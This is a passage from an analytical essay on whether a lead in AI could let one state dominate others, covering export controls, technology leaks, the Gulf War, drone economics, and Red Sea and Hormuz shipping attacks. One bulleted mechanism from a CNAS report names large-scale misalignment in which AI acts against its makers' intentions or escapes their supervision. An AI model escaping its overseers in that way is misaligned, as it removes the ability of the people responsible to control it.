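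Four years of chip export controls have not kept Chinese companies from building models that trail the best American ones by months. Nobody knows how small the gap would be without the controls. They probably limit how widely China can use AI more than how good its best model is, because a company can concentrate scarce chips on one training run but needs many more to serve a whole economy. That limit would matter a great deal if power came to depend on the number of AI workers a state could run, but it matters less for a weapon or a cyberattack that needs only a few copies of a good model.

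### Whether a leader could stop the spread

So far American companies have mostly tried to sell their AI to as many customers as possible, but a state that wanted to dominate might behave very differently. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He doubts that this would be easy and is not sure a government would attempt it.

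Even small disclosures can help a rival. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it spent more computing power on each question. Davidson thinks the graph alone made it much easier to build similar systems. Physical products are even harder to protect, because a rival can learn from taking apart a single robot or chip.

His main argument is that American AI companies would earn the most by combining their AI with foreign factories, raw materials and manual workers. AGI would give the United States an abundance of cognitive work, but most of the world's supply of these other resources is elsewhere. An American AI might, for example, direct German workers in an existing German factory as they built a new kind of robot. If several American companies competed for the contract, the German firm could keep much of the profit. The robots and the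 factories they went on to build would be in Germany.

The American government could forbid such deals, but its companies would lose revenue and perhaps customers to Chinese competitors. Many Americans would also object to making the whole world poorer, including allies, for the sake of dominance. Davidson thinks a government would be most likely to impose a ban after a small group had seized power, or as part of an alliance of democracies against authoritarian states. He also acknowledges that his argument might fail if American companies bought up the foreign factories or instructed their AIs not to help anyone copy the technology.

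Two past attempts to keep technology secret are encouraging for followers, because people who knew the secrets took or sent them abroad. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating in the eighteenth century, but Samuel Slater left for America in 1789 after memorizing the design of its spinning machines. The United States guarded the atomic bomb closely, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was nearly a copy.

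Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that automated research could stop rivals from copying the leader through leaks and spies. If AI systems in a guarded data centre made all the important discoveries, few people would understand them well enough to leak them, and a foreign agent could not get hired to do the work. He also expects the country further ahead in AI to be much harder to hack.

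The loss of human spies might matter less than it seems. Davidson agrees that spying would decline, but he thinks selling and publishing have always spread more technology than spies have. Automation would also make a successful theft far more valuable. Fuchs could pass on what he knew, but he could not hand over the rest of the Los Alamos laboratory. A thief who stole the weights of an automated researcher could run as many copies of it as his country's chips allowed.

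Kokotajlo also argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI advanced without any sudden leap. He reasoned that over the past century, a lead of about 20 years in military technology would have been close to decisive. If AI speeds up invention, a much shorter lead can bring 20 years' worth of progress. At a hundred times the normal pace, six months would bring 50 years' worth, and even the 93 days that Raschka measured would bring about 25.

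He argues that rivals could not copy fast enough to keep up, because human engineers would still need months to take a new product apart, work out how it was made and set up a factory. By then the leader would have replaced it with something better.

Davidson objected that the engineers doing the copying would have AI too. AI should speed up both copying and invention, and copiers start with a finished example to study. So the disagreement depends largely on how good the followers' AI would be. If American companies kept selling their best models abroad, a German firm could use them to copy American products. Otherwise, it would have to use Chinese AI or its own.

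Kokotajlo thinks AI that was six months behind during such an acceleration would be hopelessly slow, and Davidson accepts that this is plausible. Davidson compares a gap of that size to having a thousand times more researchers, who also think four times faster. But he expects AI's own progress to level off eventually, and followers to have nearly equal systems soon after. If it then took years to fill the world with robots and factories, they would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks the leader would have more than half of the world's useful factories and machines before followers caught up.

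Production is the weak point in Kokotajlo's conversion of months into decades. Fifty years of invention done in six months would consist mostly of designs, which a state would still have to build before it could fight with them. At Davidson's rate of one doubling a year, six months would add only about 40 per cent to a country's factories and machines. The Gillis' account of the stealth fighter also suggests that production would lag, since engineers learned to build it by testing real aircraft. AI could plan better tests and simulate many of them, but engineers would still have to wait for some results.

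If a few months' lead in AI ever proved decisive, it would more likely be through software than through a larger army of robots, because the leader could copy a new cyberweapon or a better missile-tracking program onto every machine it owned within hours.

### What experts expect

Foreign-policy experts are almost evenly divided on whether AI will spread. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations published *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey of more than 350 people from around the world with knowledge of AI, security, governance, civil society or law. On scales from 0 to 100, respondents estimated how concentrated the ability to build frontier models would be in 2035 and how coherent the rules for AI would be.

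| Expectation for 2035 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Dozens of states and other actors can build frontier models | 54% |
| Only two or three actors can | 46% |
| Rules for AI score below 50 for coherence | More than 80% |

On the first question, only 10 per cent of respondents gave a score between 40 and 60, and most of the rest clustered towards one end or the other. The Council suggested that respondents might disagree about whether bigger models will keep getting better, or might define diffusion differently.

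Neither answer implies that one state would dominate. Two or three actors could include both an American and a Chinese company, which would leave each country with a rival, or they could all be American. Dozens of actors able to build frontier models could still have very unequal numbers of chips. Most respondents were experts on policy, not AI, so the survey is better evidence of how governments' advisers think than of what the technology will do.

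More than 65 per cent of the respondents thought that frontier AI would spread more widely after a major open-source release, or if a group of developing countries pooled their computing power. More than 60 per cent thought that it would become more concentrated if a government nationalised a leading AI company, or if a serious accident occurred, and 53 per cent thought that a conflict between the United States and China would have the same effect. The Council explained that in such a conflict both governments might invest more and guard their advances more tightly, which is the kind of effort Davidson thinks a leader would have to make.

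## Whether an AI lead would bring military control everywhere

Even if rivals failed to copy the leader's AI in time, the leader would still have to turn better AI into military superiority, including in places where weak forces have usually managed to hurt strong ones. After 1991, the United States controlled the oceans, the skies and space, but it still met dangerous opposition near enemy coasts and inside enemy cities.

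### Command of the commons

In *Command of the Commons* (2003), the political scientist Barry Posen traced American dominance to control of the open sea, space, and the air above about 15,000 feet. Countries own the airspace over their territory, but few could keep American warplanes out of it at that height. A state commands these areas if it gets far more military use out of them than anyone else, can credibly threaten to shut others out, and can defeat a challenger so badly that the challenger could not try again for a very long time. Other countries can still sail, fly and launch satellites in peacetime.

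Hardly any other state could afford the forces behind this command. In 2003 the US Navy had 54 nuclear-powered attack submarines to protect its hold on the open ocean, each costing more than $1 billion. It also had 12 aircraft carriers, and a new one cost about $5 billion. The United States owned nearly half of the world's active satellites, and more than 50 of them supported that year's invasion of Iraq. Specialised aircraft jammed enemy radars and fired missiles that homed in on them, so bombers could fly high in relative safety. Bases abroad and equipment stored around the world let American forces fight far from home at short notice.

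Britain commanded the sea in the nineteenth century, but its ships could hit only targets within range of their guns. American satellites could later find targets deep inland, and American aircraft could often destroy them.

### The contested zones

Posen did not expect this superiority to hold everywhere. He argued that American forces would enter a contested zone near enemy territory, where even poor opponents had a good chance of hurting them. This zone covered low altitudes, coastal waters, and land that suits infantry, such as cities, mountains and jungle.

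He gave five reasons. Local fighters usually care more about the outcome than the Americans do, and they have plenty of young men. They know the ground and can prepare it for defence. Many have studied how the United States fights. Weapons for close combat cost far less than submarines and satellites.

Simple guns and shoulder-fired missiles are dangerous to expensive aircraft at low altitude. In one 2003 raid, Iraqi guns damaged 27 of 35 American attack helicopters and brought down another. Pilots who fly high to avoid such fire find it harder to tell a tank from a decoy, which is partly why NATO did little damage to Serbia's army in Kosovo in 1999. NATO could still destroy bridges and power stations, which an army cannot hide, and Posen thinks this made Serbia accept a deal. A state with an AI lead may therefore get much of what it wants without controlling the contested zone.

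Coastal waters expose ships to mines, small submarines and missiles fired from land. Iraqi mines badly damaged two American warships on one day in February 1991.

Fighting in cities uses up infantry quickly. Posen cites a military rule of thumb that a company needs a day to take one well-defended city block and loses 30 to 40 per cent of its soldiers doing so. After two such fights it would need months to recover. The US Army had about 180 active infantry companies, so taking about 360 blocks would have exhausted them all. Posen was predicting heavy losses, though, not American defeats.

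### What China has changed since 2003

Posen thought that no country could challenge American command in the near to medium term, but that an economic and technological equal eventually might. By 2010 the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) was warning in *Contested Commons* that new powers were increasingly challenging American dominance.

China has gone furthest in challenging American military control. Its land-based missiles threaten ships well over a thousand kilometres from its coast, and some can reach the American base on Guam, about 3,000 kilometres away. Its air defences make flying above 15,000 feet dangerous. In 2007 it destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile, showing that it could attack American ones. Posen noted that the United States could deny enemies the full use of its GPS navigation system, but China completed its own worldwide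 system in 2020.

An article quoted in Isegoria's *The Navy’s mission is now to establish sea control where possible* treats the US push to build more submarines and the Marine Corps' plans to fight from inside threatened areas as implicit admissions that the United States no longer has uncontested command of the sea.

China has mostly expanded the area where it can contest American military control, without taking control itself. It can make the western Pacific very dangerous for American ships, but it could not stop them from crossing the Atlantic. Nobody knows how well its missiles would hit moving warships in a real war, and the United States now has thousands of small satellites, which are harder to knock out than a few large ones. Still, a state leading in AI that wanted military control everywhere would face much stronger defences than Serbia's or Iraq's.

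### Why AI might open the contested zones

Advanced AI could weaken most of Posen's five reasons. Robots could replace infantry, so the leader would no longer run short of soldiers or lose public support because of casualties. Cheap drones could watch every street and valley, making local knowledge and camouflage less useful. If the leader used weapons its enemies had never seen, their earlier study of its tactics would be useless.

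The best-known version of the argument is in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compares superintelligence with the technology that beat Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors, stealth and tank sights, none of which was "godlike or unfathomable".

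He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. That is at least ten times the normal pace, so a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead of 20 or 30 years over Iraq. He expects robot factories to then mass-produce the new weapons, including billions of drones.

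### How much technology explains the Gulf War

Some of Aschenbrenner's figures are doubtful. He puts Iraqi deaths at 20,000 to 50,000, but John Mueller argued in *The Perfect Enemy* (1995) that the military and the press had exaggerated the death toll, and that the coalition routed the Iraqis without killing many of them. However, nobody disputes that the coalition's losses were tiny.

Stephen Biddle's *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) examined why coalition losses in the 1991 Gulf War were so low. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing that preceded the ground war, and Iraq's elite Republican Guard fought back. The US Marines lost fewer of their 1960s tanks than the US Army lost of its newest model. In exercises in the California desert, American units with the newest tank nearly always lost to a skilled opposing force that simulated the Soviet-built T-72s used by the Republican Guard.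 So technology alone could not explain the low losses.

Biddle argued that the technology let skilled soldiers punish Iraqi mistakes with unprecedented severity. He studied the Battle of 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry regiment destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of its own to enemy fire. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The mounds could not stop a shell and showed the Americans where to aim. The Iraqi lookouts also gave no warning, so many crews were away from their vehicles when the attack began.

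Researchers had rebuilt the battle in a computer simulation, and Biddle used it to see what would have happened if the Iraqis had avoided these mistakes or the Americans had lacked some of their advantages.

| Iraqi mistakes | American forces | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning | As in the real battle | 2 |
| No warning only | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Poor positions only | As in the real battle | About 2 |
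| Neither | As in the real battle | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Without thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions only | Without thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Without thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Poor positions and no warning | In a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

Avoiding one of the two mistakes barely helped the Iraqis against the full range of American technology, but when they avoided both, the Americans lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles. The American formation also mattered, since a badly organised attack with the same equipment lost more than ten times as many vehicles.

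Biddle concluded that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but does little to change wars between equally skilled ones. If that is true of AI, the leader could crush a badly run army with few losses but would still suffer heavy losses against a good one. His simulation covered a single battle in open desert, however, so it is weak evidence about fighting in general.

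Biddle's results also partly support Aschenbrenner. The better the attacker's technology, the fewer mistakes a defender can make without losing, and a lead larger than the one in 1991 might require more skill than any army could achieve. Digging in worked in the simulation because thermal sights cannot see through earth and shells cannot penetrate enough of it. AI-designed sensors or weapons that overcame those limits could defeat even a defender who made no mistakes.

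AI could help weaker armies avoid elementary mistakes. A model several months behind the best could probably remind a commander to set lookouts and dig tanks in properly, though soldiers would still have to do both well under fire.

Rivals also learn from wars that others fight. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) describes how China's military studied the 1991 campaign. The military mainly concluded that its army, navy and air force had to fight together with modern technology, and it paid less attention to the difference in skill between the two sides. If this account is right, China's forces may have the equipment to resist a technological leader but lack some of the competence that Biddle thought essential.

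### Opponents who hide and adapt

Political scientist Alex Weisiger, who wrote the Perry World House analysis of AGI and security, doubts that better decisions would bring easy victories even against ordinary armies. His first reason is that a sensible enemy will act unpredictably. Suppose a defender must put its reserves behind one of two hills, and the attacker can strike only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker will guess right half the time, however intelligent it is.

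Even a brilliant military plan is a gamble. Germany conquered France in 1940 by sending its main force through the Ardennes forest while the Allies expected it further north. If the Allies had realised this sooner, they might have cut off and surrounded the attackers. Weisiger thinks an AGI might find the best plan available, but that the plan could still fail.

Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, so armies spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time. An AGI could find the way through such a defence with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. Defenders with their own AI and enough supplies might become even harder to dislodge.

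Opponents also adapt. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jamming and with netting hung over roads and positions. Any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. Weisiger therefore expects an AI-equipped army to lose equipment constantly and to be able to fight only as fast as its factories replace the losses.

He thinks cyberattack is where AGI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin, but Russia had every reason to use its best cyberweapons against Ukraine and did not disable the country. He also points out that an AGI would have no reliable way into computers disconnected from outside networks. Access is still sometimes possible, since the Stuxnet worm reached isolated computers at an Iranian nuclear plant on USB drives more than 15 years ago.

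Early military AI may also have blind spots that enemies learn to exploit. CNAS (2026) warned in April that general-purpose AI systems fail in unfamiliar ways and are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation.

Weisiger accepts that AGI would widen the gap between modern and backward armies. But he claims that it would bring smaller gains against another advanced army, and that many of the benefits of speed would arrive before AGI.

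### If AI also speeds up design and manufacture

Weisiger mostly considers an AGI that commands and fights with weapons much like today's. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to invent new weapons and build them in vast numbers, which would weaken several of Weisiger's arguments.

A defender who tosses a coin to choose which of two hills to put reserves on can stop an attacker from predicting the choice. But the coin toss won't protect the reserves if the attacker has drones constantly watching both hills or enough missiles to hit both.

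Militaries need time to adapt to new weapons. In Ukraine the two sides have roughly similar industries, and each has had months to respond to the other. Iraq had no such chance in the 1991 ground war, which lasted 100 hours. If the leading state could introduce a new weapon every few weeks while its rivals needed a year to counter each one, their defenses would always be designed for older weapons.

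The limit on resupply would weaken too, but only as fast as factories grew. In 2003 the American military said it needed 200,000 satellite-guided bombs, and it wanted to raise production to 2,800 a month. At that rate, the bombs would take about six years to make. Robots could shorten this greatly, but the leader would have to build them first.

In 2026 the United States has the best AI but still depends on China, its main rival, for drone parts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that making autonomous drones in large numbers would require a huge expansion of manufacturing, as well as alternatives to Chinese components that do not yet exist. Using the drones well would mean redesigning military doctrine, training and logistics, and the next war might not leave time for that.

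Software spreads through an armed force much faster. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's internal AI platform went live 54 days after the order to build it and had 1.7 million users about six months later. Those users processed more than 11 million documents. This may save a great deal of staff time, but processing documents is very different from capturing a defended city.

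China is also rapidly deploying autonomous drones and writing swarms of them into its military doctrine, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*.

Weisiger's objection about blind spots seems the most likely to hold up. Rapid invention would increase the risk of them, because an army that replaced its weapons every few weeks would have little experience of how they failed. It would discover more of its mistakes in battle instead of in exercises. The leading state could reduce the risk by testing longer, but it would lose some of the speed that made it dangerous.

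His argument about politics would also hold, because winning battles does not make a population obey. An occupying power might still need the cooperation of the people it conquered, however good its weapons were.

### Turning AGI into national power

Military force is only one way in which AGI could strengthen a state. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and lists five mechanisms through which it could shift power between the United States and China:

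- faster economic growth and more productive capacity;
- greater control over the information that people around the world receive;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI acts against its makers' intentions or escapes their supervision;
- political effects that follow from these changes.

Several of these could weaken a state as well as strengthen it. A country that lost control of its AI might suffer more harm than any enemy could inflict, and one that automated millions of jobs might become too divided to use its advantage. Stokes recommends programmes to protect social cohesion for this reason.

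Stokes does not expect AGI to turn into dominance automatically. It must be able to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes turning it into dominance might not work. For example, an AGI could plan a submarine programme perfectly and still add few submarines to a navy whose shipyards were full. Stokes describes his method as informed speculation, so his framework is more useful for finding where a lead might fail to become power than for estimating how often it would.

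Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* predicts that AGI will affect security most through information. It argues that AGI could produce a strategic surprise only if its applications were visible to others and built into military forces. The visibility requirement seems too strict, since a cyberweapon could surprise an enemy precisely because it was secret.

Stokes also divides the competition into phases, from a time when neither country has AGI to a time when both do. He warns that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can tell that it has arrived. In that case, there might be no clear period in which one side has a usable monopoly.

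### How large the lead would have to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a slight lead in AI might not be decisive. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels, where level 30 might be decisive against level 15 but not against level 29. Advocates of racing to AGI seem to assume instead that at some level AI becomes decisive against everyone who is even one level behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Robotics has advanced more slowly than software, so better AI might not quickly produce weapons in those numbers. A rival could also shorten the lead by stealing from AI companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put these companies at about level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the fifth level would stop the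 most capable governments.

Raschka measured a gap of 93 days between the best American and Chinese models. If invention ran at ten times its normal pace, that gap would amount to about two and a half years of military progress, roughly a tenth of the lead that Aschenbrenner credits to the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War.

Most countries are much further behind than China, and many have weaker armed forces than Iraq had in 1991, when the United States defeated its army with ordinary technology and well-trained soldiers. The leading state might not need a burst of invention to defeat them.

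## Cheap weapons in the hands of weaker states

A state with a large AI lead could probably defeat most armies, but weaker opponents that never won a major battle have sometimes kept stronger ones from getting what they wanted. An equalizer is a capability that lets a weaker state deny a stronger one its goal at far lower cost. Many weapons hurt the stronger state without denying it its goal. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia, the worst American loss of the war. Three days later the coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait.

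### The cost of shooting down a drone

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed drone that flies up to 2,000 kilometres and explodes on its target. Russia has fired many thousands of them at Ukraine. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that each costs $35,000. About one in ten hit its target between September 2022 and December 2024, so Russia paid about $350,000 for each target it struck. Russia's most cost-effective missile cost around $1 million per target.

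The defender's costs depend mostly on which weapon it fires. The newest interceptor for the American Patriot air-defence system costs $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). An AMRAAM, a missile that fighter aircraft fire at other aircraft, costs $1.03 million (CSIS, *Last Rounds?*). Small drones that chase and destroy other drones are much cheaper. *Iran war's new defence lesson* (Stephen N R, 2026) describes a race to build them for $5,000, and Broad Horizon, a minor analysis site, puts the price of Ukraine's at $1,000 to $2,500.

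Suppose an attacker launches 100 Shaheds, which cost $3.5 million, and the defender destroys 90 of them with one shot each.

| Interceptor | Price | Cost of destroying 90 drones | Defender's spending per dollar of the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $3.9 million | $351 million | $100 |
| AMRAAM | $1.03 million | $92.7 million | $26 |
| Planned interceptor drone | $5,000 | $450,000 | 13 cents |
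| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,500 | $225,000 | 6 cents |

The calculation leaves out radars, crews and missed shots, but the cost gap is large enough to cover them. A defender could fire thirteen of the Ukrainian drones at each Shahed and still spend less than the attacker. The price of the Shahed is uncertain. The Kyiv Independent reports estimates as low as $20,000 and describes hacked documents in which Russia negotiated prices of up to $290,000 for Iranian-made ones. Even at $290,000, a defender using Patriots would spend $12 for every dollar the attacker spent.

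Spending $1 million to shoot down a cheap drone can still be worthwhile, since a drone that destroys a power station does far more damage than that. The cost ratio mainly affects how long each side can keep fighting.

### Running out of interceptors

CSIS found that American forces rarely fired Patriots at drones in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, so the usual comparison between a cheap drone and a Patriot missile doesn't fit that war. Against drones, they mostly used aircraft with guns or air-to-air missiles. They needed Patriots for Iran's ballistic missiles, which cheap interceptors cannot stop.

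Broad Horizon estimates that such a missile costs $1 million to $3 million. If the defender fires two Patriots at each, as crews often do, it spends about $3 to $8 for every dollar the attacker spends. The United States could afford that ratio for a long time, but it could not buy the interceptors fast enough.

Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the war. Firing two Patriot interceptors at each would have used 20 months of production at the current rate of about 600 a year, roughly half of which goes to allies. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) reported that American forces had used more than 1,000 Patriot interceptors in the war and would receive only 172 in the fiscal year. The manufacturer plans to make 2,000 a year by 2030, but a new order now takes about four years to fill.

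Some of America's partners ran even lower on interceptors. Fox News cited estimates that Bahrain had fired up to 87 per cent of its Patriots, and Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates about 75 per cent. Ukraine and Taiwan were waiting for the same missiles. A weaker state can therefore make the leader use up weapons it was keeping for a stronger rival.

Iran faced limits as well. Its missile launches fell by 90 per cent within a week and its drone launches by 83 per cent. CSIS therefore judged that the United States had enough munitions to continue that war, though perhaps not to fight China afterwards.

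### Drones on the Ukrainian front

Ukraine and Russia each build millions of drones a year, mostly small ones that a pilot steers through a camera. Ukraine, with a smaller army and less artillery, has used them to inflict very heavy losses on massed armoured attacks. Russia has been unable to break through Ukrainian lines since the first months of its 2022 invasion, and in 2025 it captured less than 1 per cent of the country. Drones are only part of the reason, since minefields, artillery and Western aid were already holding the front when drones were still scarce.

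Russia responded by building its own drones in similar numbers, jamming Ukrainian radio links, and sending infantry forward in groups of a few men instead of armoured columns. When jamming became effective, both sides began flying drones connected by long fibre-optic cables. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) concludes that the initial advantage eroded once both sides had drones. Drones still prevent a quick Russian victory, but they also make it hard for Ukraine to retake land.

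AI has helped to a limited extent. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300. But every drone system still needs at least one human pilot.

### Naval drones against the Black Sea Fleet

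Ukraine's clearest success was at sea, although it began the war with almost no navy. Russia's Black Sea Fleet blockaded its ports, and in July 2023 Russia withdrew from a UN-brokered deal that had let grain ships through. By then Ukraine had developed naval drones, uncrewed speedboats packed with explosives that cost roughly $250,000 each. In five weeks in early 2024, these drones sank a missile corvette, a large landing ship and a patrol ship, each worth tens of millions of dollars.

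Russia moved most of its larger ships from Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, to Novorossiysk, more than 300 kilometres further east. It also put barriers across harbour entrances and hunted the drones with helicopters. Ukraine opened its own shipping corridor along the western coast in August 2023, and within about six months its sea exports were close to their pre-war level.

Ukraine has kept Russia from enforcing a blockade since 2023, but it has not stopped Russia from using the Black Sea. Russian ships still launch cruise missiles from its eastern part, and Russian drones and missiles still hit Ukraine's ports. Ukraine had help that other weak states might lack. It used British and French missiles to strike Sevastopol, and Turkey closed the straits to warships, so Russia could not replace its losses with ships from other fleets.

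### The Houthis and Red Sea shipping

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that governs much of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in November 2023, saying they wanted to force Israel to end its war in Gaza. Over the next 14 months they attacked more than 100 ships with drones and missiles, sank two and killed four sailors. Most large shipping companies sent their vessels around southern Africa, which added about ten days to a voyage from Asia to Europe. Traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about half.

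The United States organised naval escorts, shot down hundreds of drones and missiles, and began bombing Houthi targets in Yemen in January 2024. A heavier campaign that began in March 2025 cost more than $1 billion in under two months. It ended in a truce that covered only American ships, and in July the Houthis sank two more freighters. They paused their attacks after the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025.

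For almost two years, one of the poorest territories in the world kept the strongest navy from reopening the route. The Houthis only had to convince insurers and shipowners that the risk was too high, which they could do without defeating the navy or even damaging a warship. They were much less successful at changing what Israel did in Gaza.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Iran has used the same method on a larger scale. During the war it declared a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, through which about a fifth of the world's traded oil used to pass. An average of 138 ships a day crossed the strait before the war. Crossings by ships with their tracking signals on have fallen to 6 per cent of that, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). Total crossings must be higher, because many tankers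 now cross with their signals off and transfer their oil to larger ships outside.

American strikes hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 39 days, and AI helped choose them. An American official told Steckler's sources that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude model raised it to 5,000. Yet Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN that about half of Iran's missile launchers were intact five weeks into the war. By early May, Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait, according to American intelligence described in Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026).

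The attacks have since increased. ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026) counted 31 attacks in October, compared with 53 in the seven months from March to September. *Hormuz turns into war zone* (Stephen N R, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Iran hit at least 15 ships under American protection in the second half of November, and that the United States had lost 69 military drones worth more than $20 million each. American officials told the newspaper that recent air strikes had not reduced the attacks. The Pentagon called most of the report inaccurate.

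Iran has thus denied the United States normal shipping through the strait for about nine months. Its drones are cheap, but whether it did this at far lower cost depends on whether one also counts the bombing and the American naval blockade of its trade, which has been in force since April apart from a pause of less than four weeks. Iran has not forced Washington to end the bombing or the blockade.

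### Cyberattack and biological weapons as deterrents

A weaker state might instead threaten to harm the leading state's population. To deter the leading state, it must make the threat known and believable, and prevent the leading state from neutralising the weapon beforehand.

Cyberweapons do badly on the first requirement. A nuclear test proves that a bomb works without using up the rest of the arsenal, but a state that demonstrates a cyberweapon shows its enemy which flaw to repair. In February 2024 American agencies announced that Chinese hackers had gained access to the networks of energy, water and transport operators, apparently to be able to disrupt those services in a crisis. The discovery made the threat more visible, but the operators also learned what to look for.

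A leader's AI could find many flaws before an enemy used them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender that deters attack once its rate of discovering flaws multiplied by its rate of repairing them reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 100, the defender can discover flaws at a rate of 10 and repair them at 10, or discover them at 50 and repair them at 2. Capability beyond the threshold brings no further benefit in the model. If repair is expensive, it is cheapest to search faster and leave repair as it is.

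Better AI would speed up the search for software flaws, but thousands of separate organisations have to fix them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that findings favouring defenders assume that companies invest in defence, and many do not. A lagging state could probably still disrupt hospitals or small utilities. Such a threat is believable because carrying it out would not be suicidal, but the harm is probably too small to make the leading state give up an important goal.

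Biological weapons have the opposite weakness. They could do enormous harm, but a threat to use them is hard to believe. A contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it, which would probably have worse vaccines and hospitals than the leading state. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans possession, so a state that announced such a weapon would be admitting a violation. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing the treaty, but a weapon could not deter governments that did not know about it. A government facing its own destruction might be believed if it threatened to use biological weapons, because it would have little left to lose.

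The leader's defences would weaken the threat further. Scientists designed the first Covid-19 vaccines within weeks in early 2020, but testing and manufacturing took most of the year. A state with far better AI and automated factories could shorten all of these steps, though many people might still die. So the larger the lead, the less the threat would deter the leader. Terrorists would remain a danger because they may not care about retaliation, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make biological attacks easier for them.

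### Who gains more from cheap weapons

Some writers expect AI to spread destructive power widely. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that armies can build effective weapons from commercial parts and fairly simple models, and that the United States is especially exposed because it relies on a small number of expensive ships and aircraft. Limiting access to the largest AI models would do little to prevent this, because open models trail the best closed ones by only months, and once their weights are public nobody can recall them. Hardware spreads too, and Steckler notes that Russia buys processors made by the American company Nvidia through grey markets and uses them in its drones.

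*Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes models, which anyone can copy, from drones, which need factories, operators and maintenance. This distinction weakens the argument, because a state with a large AI lead might have more of all three.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette et al., 2026), argues that AI will favour quantity over quality. It relies on an old formula for battles in which every weapon can fire at any enemy: a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes an example in which 300 superb robotic fighters, each nine times as effective as its opponent, face 950 simple ones. The superb fighters score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the simple ones score 950², or 902,500, so the cheaper aircraft win.

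Cheap weapons put a leader that keeps buying a few expensive ones at a disadvantage, but they favor whichever side builds more, and that need not be the weaker state. Russia, the stronger side in its war, raised its Shahed launches from about 200 a week to more than 1,000 between September 2024 and March 2025, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*. The United States has built a copy of the Shahed for $35,000 apiece and agreed to buy 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles, according to Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026), but its dependence on Chinese parts would limit how many autonomous drones it could build.

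A state leading in AI might also defend itself more cheaply, as the interceptor drones in Ukraine suggest, but progress elsewhere has been slower. The United States sent thousands of Merops interceptor drones to the Middle East, but Oman Observer's *How Iran’s low-tech drones have cost the US* could not establish whether its forces had used them. Lasers that would cost $3 a shot had not been deployed, despite more than $1 billion in research spending in a single year.

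The two sides disagree most about finding launch sites. AI can search satellite images and radar faster than people can, but the RAND report predicts that it will help those hiding the sites at least as much, by coordinating decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. The report adds that no known method for combining data from many sensors is fast in every case. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a searcher needs only a good answer in most cases, and the leading state could add more sensors.

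If a dominant state can suppress a weaker state's cheap weapons, the weaker state's launches should fall and stay low, because the leader destroys launchers faster than its enemy can repair or replace them. In Iran, launches fell steeply but attacks on ships later reached a new high, which so far favours the view that it can't. But the United States fought that war with better software and mostly conventional weapons. A war in which the leader had millions of its own drones watching the coast would be a much stronger test.

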